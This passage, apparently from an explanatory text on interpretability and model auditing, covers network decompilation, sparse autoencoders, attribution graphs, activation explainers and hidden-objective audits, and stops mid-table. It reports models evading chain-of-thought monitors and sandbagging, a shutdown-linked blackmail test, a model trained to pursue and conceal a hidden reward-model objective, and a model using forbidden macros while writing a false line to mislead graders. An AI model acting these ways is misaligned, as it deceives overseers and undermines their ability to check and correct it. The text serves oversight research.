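Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual effort. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the work for small recurrent networks with a system called MIPS. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS turns such a network into Python.

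MIPS first searches many network designs for the simplest one that performs the task perfectly. It then removes redundancy from the trained weights and looks for clusters among the hidden states. On a task with discrete inputs, hidden states tend to gather around a limited number of points, often in a regular grid, although in principle they can take any value. MIPS uses an integer autoencoder, which describes each cluster with a few whole numbers, to replace the hidden state with discrete variables. The result is a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. Finally, MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

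Suppose a network has to report whether it has seen an odd number of 1s so far. Its hidden state might stay near one point after an even number and near another after an odd number. If we label these points 0 and 1, the table has four rows.

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the XOR table again, and the formula is `state = state ^ bit`, where `^` is Python's symbol for XOR. The clustering supplied the variables, so nobody had to guess what the hidden values meant.

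MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark. GPT-4, which wrote programs from descriptions of the same tasks, solved 30. According to the research institute's summary of the MIPS work, MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, and GPT-4 solved 11 that MIPS did not. The comparison is useful for judging MIPS as a way to generate code, but less useful for judging decompilation, because GPT-4 was not given a network to explain.

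Solving half the tasks is a good result for a fully automatic method, but the conditions were favourable. MIPS used the simplest network that worked, whereas developers of commercial systems choose networks for performance. Large transformers are much more complicated than these networks, and their internal states don't form such neat clusters.

### Translating a transformer into RASP

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with small transformers of the same general design as GPT-2, an early language model. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Earlier researchers had recovered RASP programs mainly from transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from RASP. Huang and colleagues instead trained their transformers in the normal way.

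They defined their own version of the language, D-RASP. It starts with two variables, `token` (the symbol at each position) and `pos` (the position itself), and has four main operations.

| Operation | Part of the transformer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | attention | scores how relevant each position is to the current one |
| `aggregate` | attention | averages a variable over positions, weighted by those scores |
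| `element_wise_op` | feedforward layer | applies a function at each position separately |
| `project` | output layer | turns a variable into scores for the next token |

The first step is to translate the transformer exactly. Its residual stream mixes everything that earlier layers have added. The translation gives each route through the network a separate variable, such as "the tokens, averaged by the first attention head". Multiplying these variables by matrices from the weights and adding the results gives the whole stream. This avoids much of the trouble with finding variables, because most of the new ones are lists with one entry for each token or position, so their axes already have names.

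Transformers use layer normalisation, which divides a layer's values by their spread. The spread changes with every input, so the translation is exact only if a fixed factor can replace this division without changing the output. Huang and colleagues train such a factor for each layer and check whether the network still behaves the same way.

An exact program isn't necessarily a readable one, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. With four attention heads per layer, each head creates a new copy of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Splitting the feedforward layer into one function per variable then doubles it. The number of `select` lines grows with the square of the number of variables, because any variable can interact with any other. The researchers' formula gives these totals:

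| Layers | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 16,201,616 |

For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, the same formula gives more than 10³² lines.

The second step, causal pruning, removes lines that hardly affect the output, regardless of how they look to a reader. The system attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates to close as many as possible while keeping the output similar to the original network's. It prunes whole groups of lines first, so it never has to write out the full program.

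The system then tries to replace the remaining pieces with primitives, which are simple operations from a prepared library. For example, a large matrix inside a `select` line might do the same job as `k == q`, which picks out the positions that hold a matching symbol. If no primitive fits a piece, people can still examine its inputs and outputs.

Throughout, Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, the program must make the same prediction at every position where the network was trained, so one wrong symbol in a long sequence counts as a failure. This is a strict way to score each input. But the 90% threshold, which the researchers say they chose by common sense, is low for a reviewer looking for rare failures, because a program can meet it and still disagree with the network on one input in ten.

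### The programs that came out

One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. Huang and colleagues decompiled a one-layer network and a four-layer network for it, and pruning reduced both the 56 lines and the 16 million lines to equivalent three-line programs. In simplified notation, they amount to this:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
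```

The first line averages all the tokens with equal weight, which gives each token's frequency. The second line uses that frequency as the token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the most frequent token gets the highest probability.

Another network copied strings in which no token appears twice. Its program first records the previous token at each position. It then finds the position whose previous token matches the current one and outputs the token there. For the string 14, 23, 6, 9, when the network has just written 23, the program finds the position after 23 and outputs 6. A person reading this program can see that a string with two 23s would cause a problem, because two positions would match. Predictions like this make code reviewable, although the 90% test didn't include such strings.

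The researchers also trained a network to recognise correctly nested brackets, up to four deep. The recovered program computes the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts the string. There is always exactly one start marker, so its proportion can be used to convert the other two into counts. The program allows another opening bracket only while fewer than four brackets are unclosed, and it allows the string to end only when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

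Training from different random starts often gave the same program. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent character had seven different graphs of connections after pruning, but all ten decompiled to the same program. Results varied more on other tasks. Of ten networks trained to copy strings without repeats, seven yielded a program, for a total of three different programs.

### Where decompilation failed

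The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected the method to work only on networks that still succeeded on the longer inputs, because earlier research had linked this kind of generalisation to short RASP programs. On 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalised, and decompilation succeeded. On the other three (copying strings with repeats, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even), no network generalised, and decompilation failed. They also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. Networks generalised on 14 of them, but decompilation succeeded for only 9 of those.

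Huang and colleagues think the failures on networks that don't generalise suggest that these networks rely on tangled heuristics and contain no short program. That's plausible, but the five other failures were on networks that answered almost perfectly at every length tested. The method failed on those because it could not replace their layer normalisation with a fixed factor. So a failure could mean that the network has no short program, or that the method can't express the one it has.

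In a further experiment, the researchers took six networks that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but poor on the longest ones, and looked for programs that only had to match them on the shorter inputs. They could then decompile three of the networks. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero once the fixed factors replaced layer normalisation. These three are perhaps the most worrying for anyone who hopes to review learned programs, because they passed almost every test of the kind they had trained on, yet the best available decompiler could not recover a readable program from them.

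None of this has yet been done with full language models. Most current models encode positions differently from the networks in these experiments, and Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would have a simple RASP program, because its training data includes so much grammar and world knowledge. They are more hopeful that parts of a model would have one. Researchers have found attention heads in real language models that, like the copying program, find what came after the current token the last time it appeared.

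### Rewriting a layer in English

A language model's features may correspond to ideas that are easier to describe in words than in code. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace part of a language model with English explanations. They first trained a wider layer to substitute for one of the model's feedforward layers, with only a few of the new layer's neurons active at a time. A language model then wrote a short explanation of when each neuron is active. Another language model read the explanations and predicted the activations from the text alone. The researchers fed these predictions back into the original model.

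This test is demanding because an explanation that merely sounds right will produce the wrong activations. Using the explanations raised the model's loss about as much as replacing the substitute layer's output with zeros, which in effect deletes the layer. The difference was not statistically significant.

One likely difficulty is that each feature is rarely active. Suppose a layer has 10,000 features and 20 of them are active on a given word. A predictor that wrongly switches on 1% of the inactive features would add about 100 false activations to the 20 real ones. An explanation such as "words about medicine" can help a person understand a neuron but be far too vague to use in its place. Paulo and Belrose conclude that more detailed explanations are needed. They tested only the explanations they had, so their result doesn't rule out an accurate description of the layer in words.

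### Limits in principle

Some obstacles would remain even with better tools. A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that carries out an identifiable computation, and a natural goal is to find the smallest circuit that explains a given behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of this problem are intractable for feedforward networks, which means that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. Many approximate versions are also intractable, but some more modest questions about circuits have efficient solutions.

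Even a one-line program can be very hard to verify against a network. A ReLU network can compute any logical formula, giving 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Checking that the program `return 0` is faithful to such a network on every input means deciding whether the formula can ever be true. This is the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving it.

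These results concern the worst case, so they rule out a decompiler that quickly finds the smallest circuit in every possible network, but not one that works well on most of the networks people train. Decompiling software has the same problem. Shypula and colleagues point out that choosing the right decompilation requires checking whether two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general, yet their decompiler usually gives a correct answer. The reduction from 16 million lines to three also shows that an easy case can look hopeless at first. But a reviewer who relies on methods like these can't be sure that the program is the smallest one, or that it matches the network on inputs nobody has tried.

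A second limit comes from the number of facts a language model stores. For example, a network might store the birth dates of a million people born within the same hundred years. There are about 36,500 possible dates, so each one takes about 15 bits to record, and the full list takes about 1.9 megabytes. Names might make the dates slightly easier to guess, but if the dates are effectively random, almost no such list can be written as a much shorter program. Similarly, a faithful program for any model that stores millions of unrelated facts must be long, if one exists.

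But a long program can still be readable. When a program needs a lot of data, programmers keep the data in a table and write a short program to look things up, so a reviewer can read the program without reading every row. The argument therefore rules out a short program for everything a language model does, but not one for how it retrieves a fact or copies a phrase. Experiments are needed to show whether the weights can be separated into rules and stored facts in this way.

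The stored facts also make it harder to judge whether a recovered program is good enough. A program that left out the rarest 5% of facts would be much shorter and could still pass a 90% test, but the missing facts might be the ones a reviewer was looking for.

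## Tools for reviewing what a large model has learned

Nobody has recovered a complete readable program from a large language model, so reviewers have to rely on partial evidence of what a model has learned. They can test how it behaves, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or examine its activations and weights.

### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, a reviewer gives the model a set of inputs and grades what it does. The reviewer sees transcripts and scores, and doesn't need access to the weights or a theory of how they work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

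Tests like this are good for comparing two models, but they are much weaker evidence about rare failures. If a model passed all 54,000 tasks, a reviewer could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about one task in 18,000, assuming the tasks are a fair sample of real use. A model that did a million tasks a day could still fail about 55 times a day.

Passing a test also doesn't show why the model passed. The Clock and Pizza networks both added numbers correctly but used different methods, and a language model may behave well because it suspects that it is being tested. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that recent Claude models increasingly suspect that such scenarios are tests, and sometimes write this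 in their reasoning. If a model refrains from blackmail only because it suspects a test, its good score is weak evidence of what it would do in a real office. If the model never mentions a test, a reviewer who has only its outputs can't tell whether it suspects one.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word becomes input to later forward passes, so the models can use the text to store intermediate results. A reviewer can read this text or have another language model, called a monitor, search it for signs of misbehaviour.

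Monitoring works only if the chain of thought contains the evidence the monitor needs. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and reported that Astra has less of it than Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it may evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

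OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But the system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's testing), as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports decreases in monitorability on the company's standard tests. A chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour when it comes from Astra than when it comes from Sol. If the flags in the 54,000-task comparison depended partly on the models' written reasoning, Astra may have received fewer of them partly because it wrote less down.

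Changes in architecture could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra alarmed several AI safety experts. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody could read their models' reasoning steps.

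### Sparse autoencoders

OpenAI concluded that its results show a need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Activations are an obvious thing to examine, because the model computes them whether or not it writes out its reasoning. But if a network stores its features in superposition, examining its neurons one by one will not identify those features.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite a list of activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. In its basic form, it takes the activations h, computes a much longer list of feature values f, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

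```
f    = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
h'   = W_dec f + b_dec
loss = |h - h'|^2 + λ*(f1 + f2 + ... + fn)
```

Each column of `W_dec` is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active at once. λ sets the balance between them. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the directions very long.

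In the triangle example from earlier, three features shared two hidden values, with directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, the hidden point is (1, 0). The three directions add up to zero, so this point can be rebuilt exactly as 1 times the first direction, or as 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times each of the others. The penalty is λ for the first description and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the one with a single active feature, which is correct here.

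The penalty can also favour a wrong answer. Suppose the first two features often occur together. Their directions add up to another direction of length 1, so a dictionary with a fourth entry for the pair can describe their sum with a penalty of λ instead of 2λ. The autoencoder would then produce one feature where the network had stored two. The penalty also shrinks the feature values. If the autoencoder describes the point (1, 0) with a value of a, the loss is (1−a)² + λa, which is lowest when a = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.1, the value is 0.95 instead of 1. Later designs changed the penalty partly to avoid this shrinkage.

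In 2024, Anthropic published a dictionary of 34 million features for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI published one of 16 million for GPT-4. One of Anthropic's features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. When researchers set this feature to a very high value, the model began claiming to be the bridge. These dictionaries showed that the method works on commercial models and that at least some features affect what a model does.

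For each piece of text, a reviewer sees a list of active features, each with a short label. A person or a language model writes each label after looking at examples where the feature is active. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), labelling is the slowest stage of the process and the stage where the process becomes less reliable. A label can also be too broad. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called feature absorption, where a feature that seems to mean "US cities" is not active for New York and Los Angeles because more specific features cover them. A reviewer who used that feature to find mentions of US cities would miss two of the most common ones.

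In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared them with linear probes. A linear probe is a single direction, trained directly on labelled examples to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes did better, especially on requests unlike the training examples, and the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

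That result is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders when reviewers already know what to look for and have labelled examples. It is weaker evidence against using them when reviewers don't know what to look for, because they can't train a probe for a problem they haven't thought of. The main remaining argument for sparse autoencoders is that they could help reviewers find unexpected things, and the auditing experiments described below tested this.

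### Attribution graphs

A feature dictionary shows what a layer's activations contain, but not how the model computed them or uses them. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace those steps for a single prompt. They first train a substitute for the model's feedforward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, rather than rebuilding its own input as a sparse autoencoder does. Each feature in the cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. As with a sparse autoencoder, the training objective combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

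The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add whatever is missing as "error nodes". They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values the original model used on that prompt. The resulting model reproduces the original output for that prompt exactly, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from other nodes. If three active features have values of 2, 1 and 4, and their connections to a fourth feature are 0.5, −1 and 0.25, they contribute 1, −1 and 1 to its input. These contributions are the arrows in the graph. Even a short prompt can have millions of them, so the software removes those with little effect on the answer. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

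Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One of their prompts was `calc: 36+59=`. The graph has two main paths, which run in parallel:

| Path | Features on the inputs | Combined feature | Feature for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | near 36, near 60 | something near 36 plus something near 60 | near 92 |
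| Last digit | ends in 6, ends in 9 | a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | ends in 5 |

Neither path gives the answer alone. Together they do, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs the combined features, which work like entries in a memorised addition table. Before its nonlinearity, a feature's input is the sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second. So its input for 1+4 plus its input for 2+3 must equal its input for 1+3 plus its input for 2+4, because both totals contain the same four parts. A feature that is active for 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so it can't represent "the sum is 5". The same limit stops a single neuron from computing XOR. The model gets around it by recognising particular pairs first and combining them in a later layer.

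The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers also tested the original model by reversing groups of features and looking at the answer:

| Features reversed | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| none | 95 |
| first number ends in 6 | 98 |
| second number ends in 9 | 91 |

The first change fits the graph, since 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the rest of the answer stays the same. The same reasoning predicts 92 for the second change, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph therefore identifies parts that matter for the last digit but doesn't fully predict how they interact.

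When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 carries over. The graph contains no such procedure, so the model's explanation was wrong, though there is no sign that the model was trying to mislead anyone. It probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add through a separate process.

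The addition example was also useful because the researchers could check every feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. They found they had mislabelled several features when they had looked only at ordinary text. For instance, they had labelled the feature for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" as "the sum ends in 5". Most language model tasks have no complete table of cases to check against, so feature labels for those tasks are probably less accurate.

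The same feature was also active in places with no visible sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict that the year was 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This use of the feature would be very hard to find with behavioural tests, because a reviewer would first need to suspect that the model uses its addition table to complete citations.

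### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they show only a small fraction of what the model does. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the substitute for a smaller, 18-layer research model. Without error nodes, the smaller model's substitute chose the same next word piece as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts.

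On unusual inputs, the errors can hide everything of interest. In one example, a user asked for malware in a sentence with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Reviewers care a lot about prompts like this because people use them to get around a model's safeguards.

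Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap, because a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, and the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had marked option B as correct. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Anthropic has since extended the method to cover attention, though many questions about it remain open.

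The substitute may also reach the right activations through different steps from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small changes in both models and comparing the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. So a reviewer should treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test the important ones on the original model.

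A graph also describes only one prompt. The weights between transcoder features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could show the general rules, but interference between features makes most of the weights hard to interpret. The researchers found the rules for addition by keeping only the features active on addition problems, but nobody has done the same for a whole language model.

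### Putting activations into words

Feature lists and graphs take trained people a long time to interpret. Several newer tools use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, the "oracle", to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training tasks included answering questions with known answers, classification and predicting nearby text. In one test, the other model had been trained to play a game of giving hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. From that model's activations, the oracle identified both the goal of the game and the word.

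An oracle can answer correctly without reading the model's thoughts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can use an activation to reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, as any reader could. The question can also suggest an answer. If a reviewer asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible.

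Natural-language autoencoders avoid that second problem because they don't require a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from only those paragraphs. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. The written explanation replaces the feature list in a sparse autoencoder, so there are no features to label separately.

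The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

```
FVE = 1 - (average squared error of the rebuilt activation)
          / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)
```

A score of 0 means the text is no more useful than guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the rebuilt activations lacked 20% to 40% of the variation.

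This objective doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even to be in English. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text turned into nonsense while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. An explanation might sound like a model's thoughts partly because the model that wrote it was trained on Claude's guesses about such thoughts.

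### How researchers check the explanations

Nobody can look up the true meaning of an activation, so all the checks are indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations relied on a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

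Another check is to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line. Using the autoencoder, researchers found a similar plan in Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences.

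The researchers also counted false statements. Explanations often include claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. A substantial share of these claims were false, and the share stayed about the same throughout training. One explanation included the name of a chronicle that never appeared in the passage, which was about Korean historical records. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the explanations for several nearby words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that repeat across explanations and try to confirm them with other methods.

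These tests check only what the explanations claim about the text. A false claim about the model's reasoning could look just as convincing, and a reviewer would have no text to compare it with. This is the method's biggest weakness for auditing, where the claims that matter are about reasoning. A description can also identify an activation without explaining what the model does with it, which is the objection in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

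Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on tasks closer to real audits, such as noticing that a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer. They reduced false claims and improved results by using activations from several layers and positions. They also found that every measure improves at first, but longer training can worsen performance on some auditing tasks. So a developer can't assume that a better reconstruction score means a better auditing tool.

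The method also takes too much computation to apply at every position in a long transcript. The first copy writes about 500 word pieces for each activation it reads, so explaining every position in a transcript of 10,000 word pieces would produce about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, but production audits often involve much longer ones.

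### A list of words the model is ready to say

A cheaper way to get words from activations is to calculate them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an activation in one layer would affect the words the model might produce, now or later in the text. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

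```
J           = average of (change in final layer / change in this layer)
word scores = softmax(W_U * norm(J * h))
```

Here `h` is the activation, and `W_U` is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word. The reviewer sees a ranked list of words.

The averaging separates an activation's general effect on the model's likely output from its effect in one context. Suppose moving along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in another. The average is zero, so "spider" doesn't appear in the list. If moving along another direction raises the score by 1 in both prompts, the average is 1, and the word appears.

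The lens often finds words that appear neither in the prompt nor in the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens found "halfway" and "done". In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it found "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations to test whether the model uses them. The model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They call this set of representations a workspace, after a theory in neuroscience, and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

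The lens is a fixed calculation, so it is less likely to invent things than a language model that writes explanations. But it produces only a list of words, and the reviewer has to work out how they are connected. "Reward" and "bias" might mean that a model is exploiting a bias or only that it is processing text about one. The basic version also covers only concepts that match a single word piece in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Most of the model's features lie outside the workspace, so a reviewer who relied on the lens alone would miss any behaviour that doesn't depend on the workspace.

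### Decomposing the weights

All these tools describe activations. Researchers at Apollo Research and Goodfire have instead tried to divide the weights into meaningful parts. Apollo Research published a first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. A more stable successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, followed later that year.

The idea is to write each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, called components, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. A two-by-two matrix can show how this works:

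```
[3 1]   [2 2]   [ 1 -1]
[1 3] = [2 2] + [-1  1]
```

Suppose the network receives only multiples of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). For (1, 1), the original matrix and the first component both give (4, 4), and the second component gives zero. For (1, −1), the original matrix and the second component both give (2, −2), and the first component gives zero. Each component therefore handles one kind of input, even though the original matrix uses all four of its numbers for both kinds. A developer who deleted the second component would change the output for (1, −1) but not for (1, 1).

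Nobody knows the components in advance, so the methods have to learn them. Training requires the components to add up to the original weights and penalises using many components on one input. In the stochastic version, a small extra network predicts which components matter for each input. The training procedure then removes random amounts of the others and checks that the output stays about the same, since a change means the prediction was wrong.

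This approach is attractive for review because the components are parts of the actual network, not of a substitute model whose steps might differ. It could also help with editing, since a developer could see which part of the weights does what. But the 2025 papers tested the methods on small artificial networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, so they could check whether the methods had found the right parts. A reviewer of a commercial model would have a much larger network and no known answer to compare with.

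### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether any of these tools would help reviewers find a problem that somebody had hidden. They trained a model to have a secret objective and asked four teams to find it.

The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and, more harmfully, lower scores to answers that advised users to see a doctor. The researchers trained the model on these documents, then taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.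 The resulting behaviours look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the objective.

Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This supports letting reviewers do more than talk to a model, but it doesn't show which part of the extra access helped. A team that searched the training data could find documents about the biases and learn the objective from them.

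Later experiments separated these possibilities by using AI agents as auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the invented study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mostly as a complicated way to search the training data.

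Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder on general text, without those documents. Agents with the natural-language autoencoder found the underlying objective in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that agents without this autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, an agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found an explanation that described this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder produced features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. This test therefore gave little support to the argument that a feature dictionary helps reviewers find things they didn't expect.

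A success rate of 12% to 15% is low for a single audit. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of finding the objective, at least one of ten would find it about 75% of the time. But someone would still have to recognise the correct report among about nine wrong ones. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Results from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and a reviewer of a new model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

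Access to data still mattered a great deal. Agents that could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no benefit. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected problems to start. Real problems may not come from documents like these, so the experiment probably makes searching look more useful than it usually is.

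### Internal evidence before release

Anthropic has used several of these tools in its checks before releasing models. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, reviewers noticed that an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Explanations of its activations repeatedly described the user as actually being a native Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. This suggested that some training examples had paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. The reviewers later found such examples, which developers can correct.

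In another case from the same audit, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the reviewers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question. The agreement is useful because the two methods fail in different ways.

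The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes a training task whose instructions prohibited macros, a kind of automated script. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written output did not discuss this choice, but the explanations of its activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. A reviewer could have found the false line by reading the code carefully, but the activations provided evidence about its purpose.

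The same tools can help reviewers check whether models recognise tests. Explanations showed signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions. The model never wrote that it suspected anything in the destructive-action test. Such signs appeared in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website.

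Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether these figures moved in the expected direction. The figures fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests. They rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards those it has when told in a prompt that it is being tested, and fell when the researchers pushed them the other way. The figures are therefore useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often a model suspects it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the explanations showed suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from responses thousands of word pieces long.

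## Editing a model by changing its weights

Auditors traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian answers to badly translated training examples, which developers could then correct. But someone who finds a fault inside a network might also try to fix it by changing the weights directly.

### Four ways to change what a model does

Suppose a model answers that the Space Needle is in Seattle and, as an experiment, its developer wants it to answer Paris. The developer can do this in four main ways.

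| Method | What the developer changes | When the change applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the text the model reads | in conversations that include the text |
| Activation steering | the values in a layer while the model runs | whenever the developer switches it on |
| Fine-tuning | many or all of the weights, by further training | in every later use |
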